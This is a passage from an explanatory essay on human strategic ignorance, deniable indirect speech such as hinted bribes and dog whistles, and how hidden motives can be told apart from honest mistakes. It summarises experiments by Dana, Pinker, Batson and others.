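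Dana and colleagues also found that people were less generous when the stranger, rather than the chooser, was uncertain about how actions led to outcomes. They concluded that many people are fair in the open game mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

### What would a generous person do?

Declining to look is revealing because of how much the information was worth. Suppose a chooser values each dollar the stranger gets at *w* dollars of their own. In the open game, the chooser can give up $1 to give the stranger $4 more, which is worth doing if *w* is above ¼.

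When the payoff is hidden, a chooser who looks can take $5 in the conflict game and $6 in the aligned one, and the stranger gets $5 either way. A chooser who takes the $6 without looking leaves the stranger $1 or $5, which averages $3. On average, these are worth

- looking and then being generous: 5.5 + 5*w*
- taking the $6 without looking: 6 + 3*w*

Looking is better by 2*w* − ½, which is positive whenever *w* is above ¼, the same threshold as in the open game. So anyone who gave up the dollar in the open game because they cared about the stranger's money should also press the button. Someone whose *w* is below ¼ would take the $6 whatever the button revealed, so they have no reason to press it or avoid it.

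If everyone chose this way, only the quarter or so who take the $6 openly would have skipped the button, and generosity would have been about as common as before. Instead, it halved, so some people evidently gave up the dollar only when they had to see what keeping it would do.

This conclusion is about the group, because any one person who skipped the button might have been selfish all along rather than looking for an excuse. Either kind of person can say they would have been generous had they known.

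### Why leave the button alone?

Even if generous people choose to look and selfish people don't bother, that wouldn't explain why there are fewer generous choices overall, because each person would be doing what they would have done anyway. It would explain only why most people who don't look take the $6.

It is well established that people act less altruistically when they can avoid learning how their actions affect others. In *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants from many studies and found that 40 per cent of participants avoided this information even when it was easily available. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it. According to the British Psychological Society, eight of the 22 articles in the analysis were unpublished,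 which should reduce the bias that arises when journals prefer striking results.

The average fall in generosity, 15.6 percentage points, is less than half the 37 points in the original experiment, although the share of people who declined to look in that experiment was typical. If people who choose to look behave as they would have if they had simply been given the information, then roughly four in ten of those who avoid it (15.6 out of 40) would have been generous if they had received it, and the other six would have been selfish regardless.

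Inattention is harder to rule out. Someone who doesn't notice the button, or doesn't bother to press it, will take $6 rather than $5. The same person might have been generous in the open game, so inattention can lower generosity even when no one wants an excuse. Grossman and Hua report that in one of Grossman's earlier experiments, far fewer people remained ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still when the payoffs appeared by default. Another experiment reduced ignorance a good deal just by putting the decision to look and the decision about the money on separate screens.

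But inattention doesn't fully explain why people stay ignorant. When ignorance is the default, they readily find out the facts if not knowing no longer gives them an excuse for a selfish choice. Some studies have found that people stay ignorant even when this costs them money, which suggests that they see some benefit in it.

People may want an excuse for themselves as well as for others. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* explains that participants in the studies Vu's team pooled never interacted and were anonymous to one another, and that the researchers couldn't connect a choice with a person. Nobody's reputation was at risk, so an excuse would mainly have protected the chooser's self-image. People may still bring habits into a study from daily life, where others often do find out. Reputation also seems to matter when it is at stake, since Grossman and Hua describe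 experiments in which a third party who might inform or punish people changed how many of them stayed ignorant.

Not looking can serve as an excuse to oneself, even though the chooser knows that they declined to look. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* models the person as if they had two selves, the later of which has an imperfect memory of the choice. A later self who remembers seeing that the stranger would get $1 and taking the $6 anyway will find it hard to feel generous, but one who remembers only not knowing can still believe they might be generous. A shrewd later self would also ask why they didn't press the button, but not looking is a weaker sign of selfishness than looking and taking the $6, because some people skip the button out of inattention.

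### The same people in three situations

To separate these motives, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, observed the same people in different situations. Over ten days, 878 people recruited online made a series of decisions that affected charities instead of strangers.

Each participant faced each of three situations twice, once with all the payoffs visible and once with some hidden until they clicked a free button. In one situation, they divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they chose between a fair and an efficient way of dividing money between two charities, so ignorance couldn't excuse keeping money for themselves, but it could spare them a difficult choice. In the third, one charity got the same amount under either option, and one option gave the other charity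 more. This choice is easy when the payoffs are visible, so inattention is the most plausible reason for not looking.

| Who gets the money | Declined to look | Fall in the share choosing the generous, fair or better option |
|---|---|---|
| Self or charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Two charities, hard choice | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Two charities, easy choice | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

People avoided information about the two charities almost as often when the choice was hard as they did when their own money was at stake. Tho Pesch and colleagues therefore say the meta-analysis by Vu's team was premature in concluding that selfishness is the main reason for ignorance. Someone who doesn't know what the other party gets has no reason to take the lower payoff, whatever made them ignorant. So even if people who stay ignorant are more likely to take the self-serving option, as Vu's team argued,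 that doesn't show they stayed ignorant out of selfishness.

The estimated share of ignorance that is excuse-seeking depends heavily on the method used. One method, which Christine Exley and Judd Kessler used in an earlier study, compares average rates of ignorance across situations. It would count only the difference between 22.5 and 20.4 per cent as excuse-seeking, which is about 9 per cent of the ignorance in the self-or-charity decision.

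Following the same people across the situations gives a higher figure. Of those who declined to look when their own money was at stake, 41 per cent looked in both of the other situations. About half of these (21 per cent of everyone who declined to look) had also given to the charity when the payoffs were open and then chosen selfishly when they were hidden, as one would expect from someone who wants an excuse. Many of the rest had been selfish in the open version too, so they may have had no use for the information.

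Even 21 per cent may be too low, because it is calculated as if each person had only one motive. Someone might ignore the charities' payoffs out of laziness and still welcome ignorance as an excuse when their own money is involved. Of all participants, 17 per cent gave when they could see the payoffs but chose selfishly when they could avoid knowing them, and nearly three quarters of these had declined to look. Those who both switched and declined to look made up about one participant in eight, or roughly half of everyone who declined to look. But about 3 per cent of participants switched in the opposite direction, so some of those who switched probably just changed their minds.

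Results from personality questionnaires fit the idea that excuses matter most to moderately generous people, since very selfish people don't need an excuse and very generous people don't want one. People who switched from generous to selfish choices scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish on a measure of concern for others. Another group avoided information only when choosing between fairness and efficiency for the two charities. They were more generous than average and may have preferred to leave a hard moral choice to chance.

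The overall rates probably don't generalise. About a fifth of the sample dropped out, those who left were less generous and less conscientious, and people looked more often in later rounds. In other settings, Grossman and Hua found that the share who declined to look ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 published studies, and they cite others, including studies of Norwegians and of donations, that found no effect. In one experiment, asking people what they believed about others made them much less likely to decline to look, for reasons that are still unclear.

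### The test, the patrol and the barracks

In ordinary life, people rarely have a button that reveals an unwelcome fact, but they often have some idea where to find it. Kurzban's book, the source of Fred's story, gives the example of a man who wants several sexual partners and avoids getting tested for sexually transmitted diseases. If he tested positive and didn't tell his partners, they could accuse him of knowingly endangering them. If he never gets tested, they can accuse him only of failing to find out, which people often consider less serious.

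The man's position is much like that of the chooser in the experiment. He probably has a rough idea of the risk, just as the chooser knew that the games were equally likely. An answer would help him protect someone else, but it would also create a duty he'd rather not have.

Police officers can have a different reason to avoid knowledge. An officer who sees someone using drugs can make an arrest, but may then spend all day on minor offences. If the officer visibly ignores the drug use, the police lose some authority and a superior may object. An officer who doesn't notice avoids both problems. Parents sometimes do the same when a child misbehaves slightly and they want neither to intervene nor to be seen letting it go.

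Kurzban argues that ignorance is valuable because you can be harmed when others see that you know. He reports that people in his laboratory punished unkind players in an economic game much less often when nobody would find out whether they had done so. This suggests that reputation matters more to the officer than to an anonymous chooser in an experiment. If nobody else is on the street, the officer can see the drugs and still keep walking.

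Institutions can also require ignorance by rule. Under "don't ask, don't tell", which the United States military ended in 2011, commanders could not ask soldiers whether they were gay, but had to discharge those who said they were. An individual commander therefore didn't need a motive for avoiding the truth. The policy spared commanders from discharging gay soldiers who kept quiet, but those soldiers had to keep hiding their sexuality.

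Colleagues can have a similar effect without a written rule. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, which sorts experiments of this kind, notes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. An officer will find it easier to go on not noticing drug use in a station where nobody else notices it either.

### Can it be rational not to know?

In the calculation above, free information never hurts a chooser who cares only about who gets how much money, since they can always ignore what they learn. Ignorance can be useful when knowing changes something else, such as what others expect or how guilty the chooser would feel. Suppose a friend has committed a serious crime and a court may call you to testify. If you foresee this, you have a good practical reason not to ask your friend about the crime, because knowing what they did could force you to choose between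 betraying them and committing perjury. If you don't know, you can answer truthfully without betraying them.

Tho Pesch and colleagues similarly argue that ignorance isn't automatically irrational, because it can protect people from punishment, spare them distress or free their attention for something more important. Whether it serves someone well depends on what they want. Not looking works well for a chooser who wants both to keep the extra dollar and to feel considerate, but badly for one who actually wants the stranger to have enough money.

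Ignorance is also riskier outside the laboratory, because people don't know how much harm they are ignoring. The choosers knew that the stranger could lose at most $4. The untested man may think he is only avoiding an awkward conversation, but the test could have shown that he needs treatment himself. If the harm were large enough, even a fairly selfish person would want to know about it, but they can't tell how large it is without looking.

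People usually reply to the claim that ignorance can be rational by saying that it helps the individual at the expense of the group. The experiment's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose everyone plays twice, once as the chooser and once as the stranger, and everyone who looks then chooses generously. The table gives one person's average total over the two rounds.

| | Everyone else looks | Nobody else looks |
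|---|---|---|
| This person looks | $10.50 | $8.50 |
| This person takes the $6 without looking | $11.00 | $9.00 |

A person earns 50 cents more by not looking, whatever the others do. But if everyone stops looking, each ends up with $9.00 instead of $10.50. Open selfishness would do the same damage, but the experiments suggest that some people who would be ashamed to take the $6 openly will take it if they can avoid knowing. People who avoid tests for disease create the same kind of problem, and as more of them do it, skipping the test starts to seem normal.

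Not finding out can also benefit other people. A town may be better off if its police overlook minor offences, though the officers then decide whose offences to overlook. Ignorance can also help people be generous. Grossman and Hua describe participants who avoided learning their own payoff, apparently so that it wouldn't tempt them away from the kinder choice. The researchers call this behaviour rare and fragile, and it often disappears when the wording or incentives change slightly.

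Where ignorance does harm the group, the obvious remedy is to show people the information by default, which worked well in Grossman's experiment. This should help most with people who weren't paying attention. People who want an excuse may look for another one, and they sometimes try to avoid the truth even when an informer might tell them anyway.

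## How can a message be clear to one listener and deniable to another?

Unlike someone who leaves a button unpressed or skips a medical test, a driver who wants to bribe a police officer needs another person's cooperation, so the driver has to let the officer know that money is on offer. Saying "If you let me go without a ticket, I'll pay you $50" would make the offer clear, but an honest officer could arrest the driver for it. The driver might instead ask whether there is some way to take care of the ticket here. This is indirect speech, which means hinting at a proposal without stating it.

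An older explanation is that people hint to be polite. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson ranked hints as the most polite way to make a request, because the listener can ignore a hint without openly refusing. Pinker (2007), in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, objected that this doesn't fit bribes or threats. When a gangster tells a shopkeeper it would be a shame if something happened to the shop, the shopkeeper doesn't take the remark as politeness. Speakers and listeners often want different things, and a hint can protect the speaker from the listener.

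### The driver and the officer

In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) turned this idea into a small mathematical model. The driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt or honest. To use invented numbers, suppose a ticket costs the driver 100, a bribe 50 and an arrest 1,000.

| | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 100 | 100 |
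| Offer money openly | 50 | 1,000 |
| Give a perfect hint | 50 | 100 |

Let q be the share of officers who are corrupt. An open offer costs 50q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000 − 950q on average, which is less than the cost of saying nothing only if q is above about 0.95. Even where nine officers in ten take bribes, the driver would lose less on average by accepting the ticket.

Real hints are not perfect. Let p be the chance that a corrupt officer understands the hint and takes the money, and r the chance that an honest officer makes an arrest because of it. A hint then costs, on average,

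100 − 50pq + 900(1 − q)r

If half of all officers are corrupt, the average cost of hinting is below 100 only when r is less than p/18. If corrupt officers take up the hint 90% of the time (p = 0.9), honest ones must let it pass more than 95% of the time (r < 0.05). At r = 0.02, the average cost is 86.5. At r = 0.1, it is 122.5, and the driver would do better to keep quiet.

Being vague doesn't help by itself. Suppose both kinds of officer act on a hint half the time. Its average cost is then halfway between the costs of silence and an open offer, so the cheaper of those two is at least as good as the hint. Pinker and colleagues show more generally that if corrupt and honest officers are equally likely to act on any remark, the driver should either say nothing or offer money openly. But if corrupt officers act on a hint 90 per cent of the time (p = 0.9) and honest officers 2 per cent of the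 time (r = 0.02), the hint is the best option whenever between about 29 and 99 per cent of officers are corrupt.

An honest officer may recognise a hint and still not act on it. Pinker (2007) notes that some innocent drivers make the same remarks, and that a failed arrest can expose the officer to a charge of false arrest. If a failed arrest would hurt the officer nine times as much as a successful one would help, the officer should arrest only when the chance of conviction is above 90 per cent. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, give an example where a corrupt officer must be 80 per cent sure of a bribe to take the money and an honest one must be 99 per cent sure to make an arrest. The driver should choose a remark that leaves the officer between 80 and 99 per cent sure.

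This protection depends on innocent people continuing to use such phrases. Once everyone understands "take care of it here" to mean a bribe, honest drivers have a reason to avoid the phrase, and an officer can more safely arrest a driver who uses it. Speakers can respond by finding new phrases, or by starting vaguely and watching the reaction. Pinker and colleagues imagine a driver who remarks on the beautiful morning, then praises officers who do their duty, then asks about contributing to the police benevolent association, and finally suggests settling the matter on the spot.

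### When the only penalty is awkwardness

People don't go to prison for trying to bribe a head waiter. But when *Gourmet* magazine sent a writer to get tables this way, he was anxious about being refused and resorted to remarks such as "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation".

Pinker and colleagues explain this with the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory of relationships. Family members and close friends share things freely, people in authority take or assign things as they please, and trading partners exchange favours of equal value. Behaviour that suits one relationship can offend in another. A dinner guest who offers to pay the host for the meal seems crass, though paying would be normal in a restaurant.

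A head waiter normally has authority over the tables, so a diner who offers him money is treating him as a trading partner instead. The diner risks awkwardness if the waiter objects, just as the driver risks arrest. If the diner only hints, an unwilling waiter can simply say that there is a long wait. Lee and Pinker suggest that the waiter has his own reason not to take offence, since he could lose customers by accusing a diner who then protests innocence.

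This extends the theory to sexual invitations, requests for donations and much else in ordinary life. It also makes the theory harder to test, because the harm of an awkward silence is harder to measure than the price of a traffic ticket.

### Hints that fool nobody

Some hints are so familiar that they leave almost no doubt about their meaning. Most adults recognize an invitation to come up and see someone's etchings as a sexual proposition, yet it still feels less awkward than asking for sex directly.

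Pinker and colleagues offer an explanation based on common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, the boy who shouts that the emperor is naked tells the crowd nothing they can't already see. But now each of them knows that the others have noticed too, and they can all laugh at the emperor.

Suppose Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. Both know what he proposed and that she turned it down. But Sally might wonder whether Harry thinks she took the invitation literally, and Harry might wonder whether Sally thinks he took her refusal literally. These doubts let them continue as friends. If he had asked her outright, both would have to pretend not to know something that each knows the other knows.

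Small doubts add up. If they are 90 per cent sure at each of four steps (she understood, he knows she understood, she knows that he knows, and he knows that she does), the chance that all four are true is only about 66 per cent.

Pinker and colleagues add two other reasons why an obvious hint might work. First, people have to agree on when to start treating each other differently, and complete certainty is an easier point to agree on than 95 or 99 per cent. Second, people act as if others were listening. A friend who hears about a blunt request knows exactly what it meant, but may be less sure about a hint because its meaning depends on tone of voice and setting.

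Listeners may want some doubt as well. Lee and Pinker describe a scene in the film *Schindler's List* in which Schindler empties a bag of diamonds in front of an SS commandant whose help he needs. The commandant says he isn't accepting the diamonds and is just uncomfortable with them on the table, then puts them in his pocket.

Pinker's 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, applies common knowledge far beyond speech. He argues that people need it to coordinate, for example in using paper money or supporting a political leader, and that laughter, tears and blushing help to create it. He treats innuendo and some everyday hypocrisy as ways of preventing common knowledge. His account connects hints with much other behaviour, but the claim that common knowledge makes a blunt request awkward still needs its own evidence.

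### Do people expect hints to work this way?

Lee and Pinker tested the theory in three experiments. In the first, 114 people read about several situations and chose what the speaker would probably say. A hint was chosen by 91 per cent for a man who wanted to sleep with his date, 86 per cent for a professor threatening a student with the loss of her scholarship, and 58 per cent for a driver offering a bribe. But no more than 34 per cent chose a hint for a new employee who needed help with an analysis, even when he was asking a supervisor he hardly knew for over three hours of their time. The most popular choice for him was always a clear and apologetic request. If hints were just extra politeness, more people should have chosen one for such a large favour.

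The second experiment tested the bribe model with 23 Harvard students, who imagined being stopped by police on a road trip through a fictional country. For each of eight counties, which differed in their fines and share of honest officers, the students divided 100 points among four remarks, ranging from a vague apology to an open offer of $50. They preferred more direct remarks when tickets were relatively expensive and less direct ones when more officers were honest, as the model predicts. For each of the three less direct remarks, they also tended to think that a corrupt officer was more likely to take the money than an honest one was to make an arrest. The model depends on this gap between p and r.

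However, the students had already completed four practice rounds with feedback based on the model's predictions, so they may have learned the rule there, even though the practice remarks were different. The model also predicted that students would put all their points on the open offer when every officer was corrupt, but many still preferred something vaguer. Lee and Pinker attribute this to the discomfort of treating a police officer as a trading partner. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure discomfort.

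In the third experiment, 31 Harvard students judged what the people in three stories would think. All but one said that an officer would be 100 per cent certain of what an open bribe meant. For the most obvious hint, the typical answer was 99 per cent. Lee and Pinker conclude that people treat complete certainty as different in kind from near certainty. The answer sheet may have encouraged this distinction, because it listed 99 and 100 per cent as separate options but grouped everything from 51 to 98 together. Still, most students didn't circle 100 for both remarks, although they could have.

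Lee and Pinker also asked how certain the officer would be that the driver knew the officer had understood, and so on through several more layers. Certainty stayed close to 100 per cent for the open bribe and fell for the hints. Part of that fall comes from the calculation. They multiplied the estimates for the later layers by the earlier ones, so the result could never rise from one of those layers to the next. The fact that certainty didn't fall for the open bribe is therefore more informative than the fall for the hints.

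A hint apparently didn't become easier to deny when someone passed it on, contrary to one of Lee and Pinker's predictions. They expected its meaning to become less certain as people repeated it, which would protect the speaker against gossip. Instead, students thought that a woman's friend who only heard about a sexual hint would be more certain of its meaning than the woman herself, and the other two stories showed similar trends. As the theory predicts, only the blunt requests left everyone completely certain.

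These experiments show what people expect to happen between imaginary characters, which may differ from what a frightened driver says. More recent support comes from a different kind of remark. "Not happy" often suggests sadness, much more than "not sad" suggests happiness. Gotzner and Scontras (2026), in *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, varied the speaker's habits and found this asymmetry for a speaker who regularly uses loopholes. They take this as evidence that people use such phrases to say something negative while being able to deny it. They did not find the effects that politeness theory predicts.

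### Signals that outsiders miss

An honest officer may understand a hint but be unable to prove what the speaker meant. In other cases the speaker would rather the wrong listener didn't notice the hint at all. Politicians sometimes use "dog whistles", phrases that sound ordinary to most people but have a special meaning for some supporters. Many jokes work similarly, because only people with the right background knowledge get them.

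Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, call this covert signalling and ask when it works better than open signalling. In their model, people signal what they are like, form attitudes towards each other, and then work in pairs. People who can choose their partners benefit from finding someone similar. When they can't choose, like students paired by a teacher, the outcome depends on whether their partner dislikes them.

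Suppose, with invented numbers, that you join a company where ten of the 100 people share your political views. If half the company notices a slogan on your shirt, five people like you for it and 45 dislike you. If you tell a joke that only like-minded people understand, perhaps two of the ten get it and nobody else notices anything. The shirt is better if you can choose whom to work with, because more allies notice it and people who would make poor partners avoid you. But if your manager assigns you a partner at random, wearing the shirt means a 45 per cent chance of getting someone who dislikes you for your views, a risk you avoid by telling the joke instead.

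This assumes that people are neutral towards someone they know nothing about. If they dislike everyone who hasn't shown that they belong, 95 people dislike you with the shirt and 98 with the joke, so the joke no longer protects you.

Covert signals therefore work best when people often have to work with partners they didn't choose, when few people are similar, and when being disliked does a lot of harm. It also helps if even the intended audience often misses the signal. If like-minded people always got your jokes, anyone who had never noticed one would have good reason to think you were different from them. When like-minded people miss most of the jokes too, that person can't be as sure, so it makes more sense for them to stay neutral toward you.

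The model may explain why people hide their views from colleagues while still looking for allies among them, as Hanson's rule benders would also need to do. But it is a mathematical argument, and Smaldino and colleagues did not estimate its quantities from real groups. The main version also assumes that outsiders never detect a covert signal, although in real life a journalist may explain a dog whistle to everyone. The researchers say that allowing some detection doesn't change the analysis qualitatively, though it might make saying nothing the better strategy.

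People can also use an ambiguous remark to find out someone's opinion. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) describes a speaker who is thrilled by an election result but calls it "interesting" instead of "amazing". If the listener is dismayed, the speaker can deny having meant it as praise. The model also covers the listener, who has to guess the speaker's opinion from the cautious word and may reply just as cautiously.

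### Simulacrum levels

Writers at LessWrong, including Benjamin Hoffman and Zvi Mowshowitz, have a looser way of classifying what people do with statements. They speak of "simulacrum levels", a phrase adapted from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard. Suppose a professor tells a hiring committee that a candidate's work isn't rigorous. Her reason for saying it could be any of these:

1. She believes it and wants her colleagues to know.
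2. She wants them to believe it, whether or not it is true, because she prefers someone else.
3. People on her side of the department say this about such candidates, and she wants to show that she is on their side.
4. She expects the phrase to move people the way she wants, and she is no more committed to her side than to the truth.

One remark can work on several of these levels at once. A new colleague might check the candidate's papers, while an old ally hears a request for support. If someone objects to the politics, the professor can reply that she was only talking about the papers.

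The scheme helps people notice that a factual sentence can be treated as something other than a report of fact. But there is no agreed way to tell which level a statement is on, and writers describe the fourth level differently. The scheme also doesn't predict how often people will speak at each level or what would make them switch levels. The accounts on LessWrong rely mainly on examples, which readers can often interpret in more than one way.

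A researcher could test part of it by separately varying the quality of the candidate's papers and the opinions of the professor's allies. If her remark changed with the papers and not with her allies' opinions, she was probably trying to inform the committee. If it followed her allies' opinions regardless of the papers, she was acting at least partly on allegiance. Telling the fourth level from the second would be harder, because at both levels she wants to influence the committee and may not care whether what she says is true.

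### What does a denial prevent?

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that a denial can succeed even when everyone knows what the speaker meant and knows that the others know it. If so, a lack of common knowledge can't be the only thing that protects the speaker.

One of her examples, as adapted in Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, concerns a white estate agent showing homes to a Black couple, Dan and Jasmine. The agent suggests they might be more comfortable in another, historically Black town, which she calls "transitional". Dan asks whether this is because they are Black, and she says that has nothing to do with it. He finds her denial outrageously implausible, but it still makes it harder for him to respond.

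Berstler explains that the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou used such cases to criticise the idea that deniability requires a believable denial. On their account, deniability depends on what the listener can justifiably do after the speaker's denial. Dan may be almost sure what the agent meant without knowing it, just as someone with a lottery ticket can be almost sure of losing but still shouldn't tear it up before the draw. Dinges and Zakkou first assume that people should act only on what they know. In their final version, they drop this assumption and hold that the speaker has deniability against a particular action if the listener lacks good enough grounds for it. Dan may have good enough grounds to find another agent but not to file a discrimination complaint.

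Sam Berstler accepts that this explains some cases but thinks that social rules can also protect a speaker, whatever the listener knows. Suppose Lucy tells Michael, a colleague she is feuding with, that of course he wouldn't like a certain job candidate, implying that he is too narrow-minded to see the appeal. Michael knows she has insulted him, but in their department people can insult each other by hint as long as they stay outwardly courteous. If he says he is hurt, he is the one who breaks the rule, so he answers with a hint of his own. Families can treat open secrets similarly, as when everyone knows that an uncle drinks but goes along with his story that he was laid off.

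Dinges and Zakkou deny that this is a form of deniability. By the definition used so far, Lucy doesn't have plausible deniability either, because the evidence could refute her denial. The dispute is partly about a word, but it also matters in practice because Dan and Michael need different remedies. Dan would benefit from more evidence, such as records of where the agent sends white buyers. Michael already has all the evidence he needs, and would be better off if his colleagues stopped treating a complaint as worse than the insult.

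Legal rules can protect indirect speech too. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself. Berstler notes that, because of this case, American perjury law largely doesn't cover misleading a court by implication.

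There are limits to what a speaker can deny. *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!* (2021), a paper on implied meaning, argues that a denial makes the listener reconstruct the context of the remark, which determines whether the denial seems plausible or merely possible. Camp thinks that speakers can be liable for a hint when the only reasonable interpretations include the hidden message. This depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable listener to take the remark, not on what the speaker later claims to have meant. Henry II supposedly asked whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest, and his knights then killed Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. By Camp's standard, Henry couldn't clear himself just by insisting that he was only exasperated, because it would also matter what he should have expected armed men to do on hearing that from their king.

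### Hinting without noticing

Lee and Pinker say that the driver in their model need not know why he chooses to hint. He may simply feel that an open offer sounds rude. The philosopher Antonio Monaco adds that someone can make a deniable remark without intending ever to deny it. In both cases the speaker can still deny what he meant, whether or not he chose his words for that purpose.

People could learn to speak this way from how others react, much as Fred may have learned to say that he would recover. A diner who once got an icy stare for mentioning money to a waiter may start to hint instead, and believe he does so out of good manners. He would be wrong about why he hints, but he would still know that he wanted to pay for a table.

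It is less clear that someone can hint without knowing what they are proposing. On the philosopher Paul Grice's influential account, meaning something by a remark involves intending the listener to recognise that intention. A speaker who is unaware of a second message can't intend anyone to recognise it, so the remark may be better described as revealing a wish. Some cases lie in between. Camp notes that people who say something risky jokingly may not be entirely sure themselves whether they meant it.

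Changing the risk a speaker faces might show whether deniability actually motivated her, which her own explanation can't settle. Suppose a manager speaks vaguely about getting rid of an employee and says she is being tactful. If she is blunt with listeners whose feelings matter just as much whenever she is sure that nobody will repeat her words, then tact wasn't the whole reason. Lee and Pinker's road-trip experiment varied the risk, and the students' wording changed with it. But the researchers had told the students exactly what each outcome would cost, so they probably knew why they were being careful.

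A hint can also combine with strategic ignorance. Henry might have spoken in real exasperation, without planning for anyone to act on his words, then seen his knights leave and decided not to ask where they were going.

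## How can a hidden motive be told from a mistake, and does it count as intent?

A series of acts can reveal a motive that any one of them leaves in doubt. One outburst can't show whether Henry II wanted Becket dead. But if people who annoyed him had kept dying after similar outbursts, and he had never told his knights to stop, each death would have made it harder to believe that he was only exasperated.

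Davis takes this approach to hidden motives in the essay that retells the gamer's story, where he compares two mistakes. Someone adding 143 and 28 forgets to carry the one and gets 161 instead of 171. A father who has resolved to talk calmly with his teenage son "loses control" and makes angry threats. Both could sincerely say that they didn't mean to. But knowing what someone wants doesn't help predict their arithmetic mistakes, whereas the father tends to lose control when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants, and threats are a way of getting it.

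| | Forgotten carry | Father's threats |
|---|---|---|
| Do the errors favour the person? | No. Nobody wants the answer to be 161. | Yes. The son often gives in. |
| Do they resist correction? | No. The person says "oops" and gets it right. | Yes. He apologises, then does it again at the next refusal. |
| Do they return after an obstacle? | No. | Yes. When his wife forbids shouting, he quietly threatens to stop the boy's allowance. |
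| Do they vary with audience or stakes? | Not much, though tiredness may matter. | Yes. He keeps his temper with his boss, who frustrates him just as much. |

Davis describes only the timing of the father's threats. The other answers in the last column are invented, to show what would point to a motive.

The question about obstacles comes from an idea Davis credits to Alex Flint. If someone scrambles a bookshelf while its owner takes a break from sorting it, she will notice and sort it again, because she wants the books in order. A simple sorting program generally won't detect that someone has shuffled a part of the list it has already processed.

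None of these answers is decisive alone. A reader's comment on Nate Soares's essay *Enemies vs Malefactors* (2023) describes a college cyclist who accepted a drink from a rider on another team, then threw the half-full bottle into a ditch. His breaches of etiquette gave him an advantage. But the person deciding whether to expel him talked to him first and found him badly confused about the sport's norms, and he behaved much better afterwards. This suggests an honest mistake, though he had also received a severe penalty, which might have stopped someone who broke the norms on purpose. Correcting people reveals more about their motives when it gives them the facts without making the behaviour less profitable.

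Innocent errors can also persist after correction. Someone who has mispronounced a word for thirty years may keep doing so and gain nothing from it.

Frustration might also explain the father's timing. A conversation that is going badly is unpleasant, and people also shout at printers, even though it achieves nothing. If he shouts at the printer as much as at his son, frustration is probably the better explanation. If his threats become more common after one has worked and less common after one has failed, he probably keeps making them partly because they get him his way.

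In Davis's most ordinary example, a nervous baker making a cake is asked, "Why did you just add an eighth-cup of vanilla?", hears "Did you just add", and says yes. The mishearing spares the baker from admitting ignorance, but the baker may simply have been slow to catch the words. To find out, someone would need a record of the baker's mishearings, including the inconvenient ones.

### Nine out of ten

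An experimenter can get a similar record by putting many people in the same position once each. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reported three small studies with 80 female students in all. Each student had to split two tasks, one with attractive rewards and one dull, between herself and another participant. When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 took the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral. In the next study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 students flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task.

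Ten fair coin flips have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. One gives ten wins and ten give nine, so if everyone had obeyed the coin, the chance of at least nine wins would have been 11/1,024, or about 1.1 per cent.

About five of the ten people who flipped the coin should have lost, but only one gave the better task away. So roughly four losers probably ignored the coin or found some reason to flip it again. The other five or so who took the better task probably won it fairly. Accusing one of the nine at random would therefore be wrong slightly more often than right, even though luck is a poor explanation for the group's results.

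In the third study, the students were more likely to accept the experimenter's assignment when it gave them the better task, as if the procedure were fairer when it favoured them.

The coin result has held up fairly well. *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999), a later paper by Batson's group, used a coin with clearly labelled sides so that nobody could misread the outcome, and the results still weren't fair. *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (Defever, 2016), a master's thesis from another university, found the same self-interested pattern among 161 participants.

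The evidence on how to stop it is weaker. In the 1999 paper, participants divided the tasks fairly when the researchers made them self-aware by putting a mirror in front of them. But if nobody had drawn attention to moral standards beforehand, self-awareness led people to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour instead. Defever suspected that mirrors work by making people feel watched and tested them as cues of observation, but they made no difference. That counts against the mirror as a remedy, though it may be a poor substitute for a real audience that could punish someone.

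Participants who flipped the coin rated their decision as more moral than those who took the better task without flipping. This could be innocent, because many of them had won fairly and had good reason to feel moral. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested this explanation and found no support for it, or for the idea that people ignored the coin because they weren't thinking about social standards. People can call a selfish choice fair even without a coin. Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* describes a related task in which 85 per cent of 42 people declined a computer's random assignment, gave themselves the short task, and thought this was fair.

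*Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies, with 256 participants in all, in which people were willing to let a coin flip decide how much money each person got only if they could fudge the result. The paper takes this as a sign that hypocrites don't deceive themselves, since someone who truly believed in letting the coin decide would have accepted a flip that couldn't be fudged. The finding is good evidence that self-interest motivated the participants, but weaker evidence that they were aware of it, because people can prefer a flip they can fudge without admitting to themselves why.

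### A choice of films

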